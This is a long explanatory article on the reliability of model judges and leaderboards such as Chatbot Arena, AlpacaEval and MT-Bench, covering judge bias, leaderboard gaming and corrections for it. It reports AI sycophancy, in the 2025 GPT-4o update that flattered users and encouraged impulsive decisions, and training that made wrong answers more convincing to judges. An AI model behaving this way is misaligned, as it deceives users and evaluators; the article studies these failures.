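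The 0.999 may also partly result from how Arena-Hard calculates its scores. Before Arena-Hard converted the verdicts into win rates, the marks on the five criteria left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and up to 90% for another judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B. After the conversion, the marks explained almost all the variation for GPT-4o-mini. So the altered answers are better evidence of a bias towards style than the correlations.

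### What newer judges do better

If the test is agreement with people, newer judges hardly look better than GPT-4. Norman and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is one third, GPT-4's 66% agreement with the experts, ties included, gives a κ of about 0.49. The best of the 21 newer judges reached 0.51 on MT-Bench. The experts' 63% agreement with each other gives about 0.45, so judges had little room to improve.

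Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48. But much of the gap between the two figures seems to come from ties rather than from κ's correction for chance agreement. The 85% excludes ties, while a κ of 0.48 fits about 65% agreement with ties included. Without ties, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70.

The improvement is much clearer on JudgeBench. Its 350 pairs cover subjects such as maths and coding, and its labels record which answer is correct rather than which one people prefer.

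| Judge | Released | κ on MT-Bench | κ on JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 96% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 agreed with people equally well, but GPT-5.4 was much better at identifying the correct answer. It might have done even better if Norman and colleagues hadn't switched off its reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge can be good at predicting what people prefer but bad at identifying correct answers.

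The strongest judges therefore have much less of the weakness in maths that Zheng and colleagues found. A judge can often work out whether a calculation or a program is right, but it can't deduce an obscure fact it doesn't know. This is probably why Remeli and Hardt's small judge did worst on SimpleQA.

### What remains difficult

Judges are least reliable when the models are close in ability, as they usually are when a developer compares two versions of the same model. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found in *The Progress Illusion* that every judge they tested correlated poorly with human judgements in such cases. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because people's votes between close models are nearly random. Xu and colleagues also found that a judge that compares every model with the same opponent ranks the models well only within a limited range of ability.

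A single verdict can also be partly luck. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The order of the answers varied at random, so order bias may explain some of the inconsistency. Averaging over enough questions cancels out random errors like these, but not a bias toward confident writing.

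Style can still mislead recent judges on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues asked judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash to rate social conversations between several people. The judges' agreement with human raters was close to chance, with a κ of 0.11 to 0.17. The judges preferred lines that sounded like an AI assistant to natural dialogue.

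Strong judges also share many of the errors they still make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the amount of independent evidence is roughly

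n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that judges can agree because they favor the same surface features, and that giving them the same marking scheme can inflate their agreement.

Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of the overlap in judges' errors. If a label is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly affected their results for ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong over a third of the time. A few bad labels could matter much more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

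It isn't clear why the strong judges' errors overlap so much. The overlap was about as large between models from different companies as between models from the same company, and question difficulty didn't explain it. Hossain and colleagues also gave three small models extra preference training to see whether their errors would become more alike, but the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That makes preference training a less likely cause of the errors models share with each other, though they didn't test whether it teaches models to make the same errors as people.

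## What happens when developers aim for the judge's approval?

A judge that gives too much weight to presentation can still rank models roughly correctly, as long as nobody has tuned them for its approval. Developers who can build a capable model usually make it write well too, so a clear, fluent answer is some evidence of ability. But a developer who wants a higher score can improve the presentation alone, which is usually much easier than building a more capable model. The score then rises even though presentation is now little evidence of ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

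Developers can make several versions of a model and publish the one the judge likes best. They can also train a model to win more approval. Wen and colleagues did this to a model using Arena votes as the reward, and its wrong answers became more convincing.

### The luckiest of 27 models

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model to a leaderboard. Their ratings will still differ by chance, because each depends on a limited number of votes. Say the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is 10 rating points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 ratings will be too high by an average of 2.0 standard errors, so a developer who publishes only that rating will overstate the model by an average of 20 points.

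| Versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent. They may not be on a real leaderboard, because all the versions face the same pool of opponents. If those opponents' ratings are slightly off, every version's rating will be off in the same direction, and picking the highest-rated version doesn't increase this shared error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess falls from 20 points to 14.

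New votes gradually reduce the effect of this kind of luck, because nobody selected the model for doing well in them, but the correction is slow if the old votes still count. A model with 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after would keep 60% of the original excess.

In practice the versions also differ in how much voters like them. Suppose these real differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The winner's rating will then be about 45 points above the average version's, with 9 points due to luck and 36 to a real advantage with voters. With new votes, its lead will fall to about 36 points.

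But a version can win more votes without being more capable. If style and content quality were unrelated and each accounted for half of the variation in the versions' appeal, about 18 of the 36 points would come from style. More votes can't correct that, because the voters really do prefer the answers.

### An audit of Chatbot Arena

Meta tested 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena in the months before it launched Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers' records of 2 million Arena battles left out unreleased models, so they also collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and none to an academic lab. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer.

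Arena published scores only for models that became public. A developer could therefore test many versions, release the best one, and never reveal how the others scored.

To measure how much this helped, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

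The Arena organisers replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was noise. They are right, but a developer who keeps only the higher-scoring copy benefits from that noise. Each copy's rating had an interval of about 21 points either side. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was nearly 11 points, and the higher of two identical copies' ratings would be about 6 points too high on average.

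The two sides also disagreed about how large the gain from private testing could be. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points from ten. The organisers estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they argued that the simulation's result depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the versions varied. They also objected to counting real differences between versions as bias, because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

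The two sides differ little on how much luck alone can raise a score. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' formula gives at most 18 points, and the exact calculation for independent errors gives 14. The much larger figures include real differences in what voters like. It's reasonable not to call those differences statistical bias, but the organisers' defence works only if the version voters like best is also the best model, which may not be true for somebody choosing a model for accuracy.

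Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models to voters less often than proprietary ones. The organisers denied favouring anyone. They said that all providers could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. That may make the rules equal, but a company that can afford to train 27 versions still benefits more from them.

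Arena has since adopted some of the reforms the researchers wanted. It now keeps a public list of retired models, and in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. But its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple versions, with no fixed limit, and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a strict cap, such as three versions at a time. The policy also doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, although the organisers had promised in their reply to require 2,000 when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel.

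### Training on Arena's questions

Private testing also gives developers real users' questions. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions of a model instead of one, their share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help predict new ones because people often ask the same things. Of the prompts the team received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate the value of this data, the researchers fine-tuned the same 7B base model three times, with the same amount of training each time, and varied only the share of examples from Arena battles. The rest of the examples came from Cohere's own data for instruction following, maths, coding and multilingual tasks. On the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

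| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 200 points against this opponent, ten times the expected gain from picking the luckiest of 27. Accuracy on MMLU, the only reported benchmark with prompts unlike Arena's, didn't improve. It also didn't decline steadily as the share of Arena data rose, since it was lowest for the model with 30% Arena data.

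Singh and colleagues suggest that the models were overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of one test instead of skills that carry over to others. They may be right, but the MMLU scores alone aren't enough to show it. Arena users ask many coding and maths questions, and a model could get better at those without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. Marking the Arena-Hard answers for correctness would have shown whether the models had become more accurate or only more appealing.

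The organisers pointed out that a gain on Arena-Hard, which uses fixed prompts and a model judge, isn't the same as a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between the two. But that figure comes from models that existed when Arena-Hard came out, and the correlation may not hold once developers train for one of the tests. The experiment therefore can't show how far the same training would move a model up the public leaderboard.

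A developer can benefit from making a model resemble the judge, even without seeing any of the test questions. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on 10,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same instructions. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies on AlpacaEval's prompts. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy only 49.3% of the time.

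The gap between the verdicts shows that the choice of judge mattered, but it doesn't show which judge was biased. Claude may have overrated its own student, or that student may have been better and GPT-4o underrated it. Bansal and Maini ran the test because some companies sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. If the same experts write the training answers and judge the results, a customer's model could gain an advantage even if no test questions leak.

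### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people who tried the model found that it wasn't the one on the leaderboard. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* explains, Meta had submitted a different version, "optimized for conversationality". Meta had partly disclosed this in its announcement, quoted by the blog thezvi, which attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version".

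The leaderboard's organisers, then called LMArena, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to update their policies and added the released version to the leaderboard, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version came 32nd.

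Luck probably explains little of the difference, and the tuning for conversation was more likely the main cause. If 27 models were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high by chance. In Singh and colleagues' test, only nine other models fell between two scores that were 38 points apart.

The released version may still have been a strong model. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a set of standard benchmarks, yet voters ranked the released version below GPT-4o, according to AiNews. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times and the voters may have seen a newer version than the one benchmarked. Benchmark scores for both versions of Maverick would show whether the tuning had changed anything besides the style. Without them, the main conclusion we can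 draw is that a rating for one version of a model can't be assumed to apply to another version with the same name.

Arena's rules now cover part of this problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before releasing a model publicly must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

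### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI had a more serious failure the same month that didn't involve a leaderboard. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

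OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

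Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The results suggested that users liked the new model. The company's standard evaluations, which cover maths, coding, chat performance and personality, also looked good overall. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model.

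The trial with users was poor protection against this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings will produce more flattery, and a trial that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. A check needs to detect something that the training didn't reward. The expert testers provided such a check, because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles and used their own judgement.

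The benchmarks missed the problem too, and the best warning came from open-ended judgements by people who knew what to look for. Ordinary users also helped to expose it once many more of them had used the model, and for longer. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the user trial or the effect of each change, so we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed by itself. The company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over concerns like the testers', even when user trials look good.

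### Developers can target benchmarks too

Developers can inflate a model's score by publishing only its best run, even on a benchmark where every question has a correct answer. In repeated runs of AIME 2024, the best score of DeepSeek's 32B student was about nine points above its average. The effect is much smaller on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

Developers can also train for a benchmark even if none of its questions have leaked. Bansal and Maini note that they can choose training data to match a public test's format and subject matter. They cite studies in which models did well on GSM8K but significantly worse after researchers altered its questions. A model that had learned to solve such problems in general should have been able to solve the altered ones too.

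Developers also have some freedom in how they run a test. Reiter (2025) describes a dispute over the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. Alejandro Cuadron ran the benchmark independently and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified but made it meaningless to compare the result with other models' scores.

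## Can the judging be corrected instead?

Some corrections to the judging reduce the advantage that a model gets from long answers, tidy layout or appearing first, but they don't help the judge tell which answer is right. For that, somebody has to check the facts or give the judge a correct answer to compare with, which makes the evaluation much like a standard benchmark.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

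The best-known correction is length-controlled AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for the models, one for length and one for the instruction:

P(m beats b) = σ( (θm − θb) + φ · tanh((Lm − Lb) / s) + (ψm − ψb) · γx )

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The tested model is m, its opponent is b and the instruction is x. The other symbols mean the following:

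- θm and θb are the two models' general strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- Lm and Lb are the lengths of their answers, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length.
- φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function keeps the length difference between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before.
- γx is the difficulty of instruction x for the opponent, while ψm and ψb set how much each model's chances depend on that difficulty.

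When two answers are equally long, the length term is zero, because tanh(0) = 0. The researchers therefore drop that term and average the remaining probabilities over all the instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( (θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) · γx )

Suppose a model has θm − θb = −0.4 and φ = 1, with the instruction term left out. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's, the judge picks it with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term the probability is 40%, so the model wins most of these comparisons only because its answers are longer.

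To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table shows the percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
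| GPT-4, June 2023 | adjusted | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on one extra sentence in the prompt, while its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction did less for Claude 2.1, whose score varied by 15 points before adjustment and 12 points after. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in usefulness.

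The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were only a little over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rose 20 places on the public leaderboard. The models that fell furthest were mostly open ones trained on preferences, which suggests that some of them had been winning because of the length of their answers.

### What the adjusted win rate still can't show

Dubois and colleagues validated the method largely by its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak (p = 0.07). They call Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may also pay more attention to surface features than to facts. Closer agreement with Arena therefore needn't mean that the judge notices more mistakes.

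The estimate is also unreliable for a model that never writes short answers. If all its answers are at least three standard deviations longer than the opponent's, the tanh function is always above 0.995. The length term is then nearly the same in every comparison, and the regression can't separate it from the model's strength. In less extreme cases, the estimate depends heavily on the few instructions where the two lengths were similar. Dubois and colleagues raise a related problem with a simpler method, which averages a model's win rates on its longer and shorter answers. A regression can't supply the missing comparisons either.

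Developers can exploit the correction too. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, which raised the score from a raw 3.7% to an adjusted 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the adjusted score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

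Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features, such as lists, to the same regression. That works for anything a program can count, which excludes the false statements in an answer unless somebody has already found them.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human voters reward length as well, so Arena's organisers applied a similar correction to their votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) is the original announcement of the method. The features are the difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists:

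P(i beats j) = σ( θi − θj + c1·z1 + c2·z2 + c3·z3 + c4·z4 )

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values for a style feature, divided by the sum of those values. For length, z is 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Each coefficient c measures how much voters reward that feature. The strengths θ then give a ranking with the measured effect of style removed.

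AlpacaEval's regression estimates a separate length effect for each model, while Arena's uses the same coefficients for all models. Sharing coefficients helps with a model that always writes long answers, because Arena can use other models' battles to estimate how much voters reward length. But it also means assuming that voters reward every model's extra length equally, even if one model adds useful detail and another adds padding.

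After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than the other three features. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. The regression could wrongly attribute some of an answer's quality to its length, for example when an answer is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning.

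Arena has kept extending the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for votes from a new kind of battle, which starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. For models with web search, Arena made the ranking without style control the default in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. Style control apparently still applied to ordinary text in mid-2026, since the rules of a prediction market listed by Struct specify the July ranking "with style control on".

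### Swapping the order and rewriting the prompt

Evaluators can also change how they prompt a model judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested several ways of doing this on five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One, from Zheng and colleagues, shows the judge the answers in both orders and counts a tie if the verdict changes. Another gives the judge a rubric for scoring accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. A third makes the judge reason step by step before it decides.

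The table shows how often the verdicts matched the correct label, averaged over the five judges. On MT-Bench, the label is a human preference. On LLMBar, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

| Method | MT-Bench (%) | LLMBar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| Both orders | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Rubric | 64.5 | 74.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.7 | 80.1 |
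| All three together | 68.2 | 70.9 |

Swapping the order of the answers seems to help on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, but much of the difference comes from ties. About a quarter of the MT-Bench labels are ties, so a judge that calls more ties gets more right. LLMBar has no ties, so every tie a judge calls counts as a mistake. In a win rate, where a tie counts as half a win for each model, swapping still cancels any advantage from appearing first, but it doesn't help when a judge picks the same wrong answer both times.

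The rubric made little difference. That isn't surprising, because a judge asked to mark accuracy still has to work out whether an answer is accurate. A judge's marks for separate criteria also tend to rise and fall together, as Feuer and colleagues found.

Step-by-step reasoning is the only method in the table that can add knowledge, since a judge may work out an answer that it wouldn't have found at once. With it, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 74% to 87%. Its preference for formatted answers over plain prose with the same content also fell from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the formatted one. But this preference was still 0.73 with the combined method, which gave the best results on MT-Bench, so a judge can agree with people more often and still favour formatting. Soumik recommends removing the problem by putting all the answers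 into the same format before judging.

### Adding more judges

A panel of judge models can cancel out the quirks of individual judges. For essays on German public law, *GPBam* (2026) uses three judges from different developers and takes the median of their marks, so one unusually strict or generous judge has little influence.

Panels are less effective at correcting mistakes that their judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three large language models with a cheaper, specialised judge. In 84 cases where the specialised judge was confident and wrong, the median verdict of the three language models was the same wrong one 73 times. The median also never beat the most accurate single judge, and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because the researchers identified it using the same data, whereas an evaluator would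 have to choose one in advance.

Majority voting is also weak when judges are too generous. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that judges are good at recognising correct answers but poor at recognising incorrect ones. Suppose each of three judges accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would reject only 35% of wrong answers, fewer than one judge alone would. If a single rejection were enough, the panel would reject 78% of wrong answers, but also 14% of right ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of research at the National University of Singapore, likewise reports that majority voting helped only slightly and that giving a minority a veto worked much better.

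AICET also describes a correction that uses each judge's known error rates. Take one judge with the rates above, and let t be the true share of right answers. The share that it accepts is

0.95t + 0.60(1 − t)

If the judge accepts 80% of one model's answers and 87% of another's, solving for t gives true accuracies of 57% and 77%. The models then differ by 20 points in true accuracy but only 7 in the judge's acceptance rate.

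People have to label a sample of answers as right or wrong to learn the judge's error rates. AICET reports that five labelled datasets were enough to reduce the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best 14-model panel. But the rates may not apply to a new model. If the first model wrote more persuasively, and the judge accepted 70% of its wrong answers instead of 60%, its true accuracy would be 40%, but the calculation would still give 57%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made wrong answers more convincing, which suggests that this could happen in practice. It is safer to label answers from the model being tested.

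### Checking the claims behind the votes

In July 2026, Arena also introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena draws a random sample of battles, extracts the claims that the web could confirm or refute, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The chat model with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. A Bradley–Terry model then fits one rating per chat model to both the votes and the factual results, with a default weight of 25% on the factual results.

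The system has checked more than 2 million claims. In ordinary text battles, answers contained five claims on average, and the system rated 87% of the claims as true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would be entirely true only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The models' factual scores had only a weak positive correlation with their scores from votes, so votes are a poor guide to which model gets its facts right.

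Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. Models at the top of one ranking tend to fall when evaluators combine it with another ranking that is only loosely related, so the drop alone doesn't show that these models were unusually inaccurate.

The factual score also has gaps. It averages over claims, so an answer with two errors in twenty claims scores the same as one with a single error in ten, and a trivial error counts as much as a dangerous one. A model that makes no checkable claims never loses on this score, though the votes are meant to penalise such evasive answers. The results also depend on the search agents, which can make mistakes. The main leaderboard still shows the combined ranking only if a user selects it.

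### Giving the judge the right answer

Evaluators can show the judge the correct answer when a question has a known one. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference answer for each of their ten maths questions, its grading failures fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether this works because the reference supplies knowledge that the judge lacks. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong. Model judges then tried to pick the right answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, split by whether the judge could answer the question itself.

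| Judge | Could answer it? | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were reliable only on questions they could answer themselves. Giving them an expert's answer removed most of the difference in reliability between those questions and the rest. Newer judges can answer more questions, so they need reference answers less often, but the questions that best separate the strongest models are often ones that a judge of similar ability gets wrong.

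The reference has to be correct, but who wrote it matters less. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average κ for marking single answers was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answer and 0.69 with an expert's. With a deliberately wrong reference, it fell to 0.21. This matters in practice because GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's references for maths and reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues found wrong answers or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40.

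More recent experiments in three languages confirm that judges without a reference answer give too much credit to incorrect answers (Kranti and Vajjala, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, July 2026). Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though this is the most extreme result and not a typical error rate. Comparison with human marks showed that the changes were generally improvements. One reason for the leniency may be that a fluent answer looks good when there is nothing to compare it with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) finds that marks given without a reference cluster near the top of the scale.

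A reference answer can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given official answers to legal questions marked 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while human raters accepted 72.0%. The judge passed very few wrong answers but failed many right ones that were less specific than the official answer. Judges also don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that they may ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, and that changing the prompt doesn't fix this.

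References help least when a prompt has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain was automatic, because the correct answers repeated the reference. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors, though the effect was statistically uncertain. When a question had a single correct answer, no method the researchers measured was more precise than a program that compared responses with an answer key.

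Reference-guided judging is therefore more an extension of standard benchmarks than an alternative to them. It needs a fixed set of questions with checked answers, and its main advantage over a marking program is that it can accept a right answer in different words. Krumdick and colleagues' experts took about an hour to write and check each question and answer, but evaluators can reuse that work for every new model. For a request with no single right answer, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, controlling for length and layout makes the comparison fairer, but someone still has to check facts such as whether the beaches in the post exist.

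## What do standard benchmarks miss?

The Federal Reserve question that Zheng and colleagues put to two models also shows what a test with an answer key can miss. When the user asked what happens if the Fed buys bonds, the base model LLaMA-13B wrote that the Fed does this to increase the money supply. That is the right idea, although the model ignored an instruction to output only the answer. When the user then asked for everyday examples, the model could do little more than repeat that phrase. Someone who read only the first answer would have concluded that the model knew some economics, without noticing that it couldn't explain the idea.

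On MMLU, LLaMA-13B scores about the same as the Vicuna-7B trained on full ShareGPT conversations, but it scores less than half as high on MT-Bench. It also scores slightly lower on MT-Bench than the smaller LLaMA-7B, despite scoring nearly 12 points higher on MMLU. The extra knowledge didn't help because neither base model had been trained to hold conversations.

### First on MMLU and last on AlpacaEval

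A model can have the same problem after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on each of twelve datasets, including Flan V2, a collection of existing language-processing tasks with instructions written by people. The Flan V2 model got 50.6% on MMLU, the highest score for any single dataset, but it had the lowest AlpacaEval win rate, beating text-davinci-003 in only 3.2% of comparisons.

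The table compares it with two models trained on chattier data. The benchmark average is a simple mean of scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, TyDiQA and HumanEval.

| Training data | Average answer in the data (tokens) | MMLU | Benchmark average | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 33.6 | not tested |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 32.5 | 63.1 |
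| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 36.3 | 70.5 |

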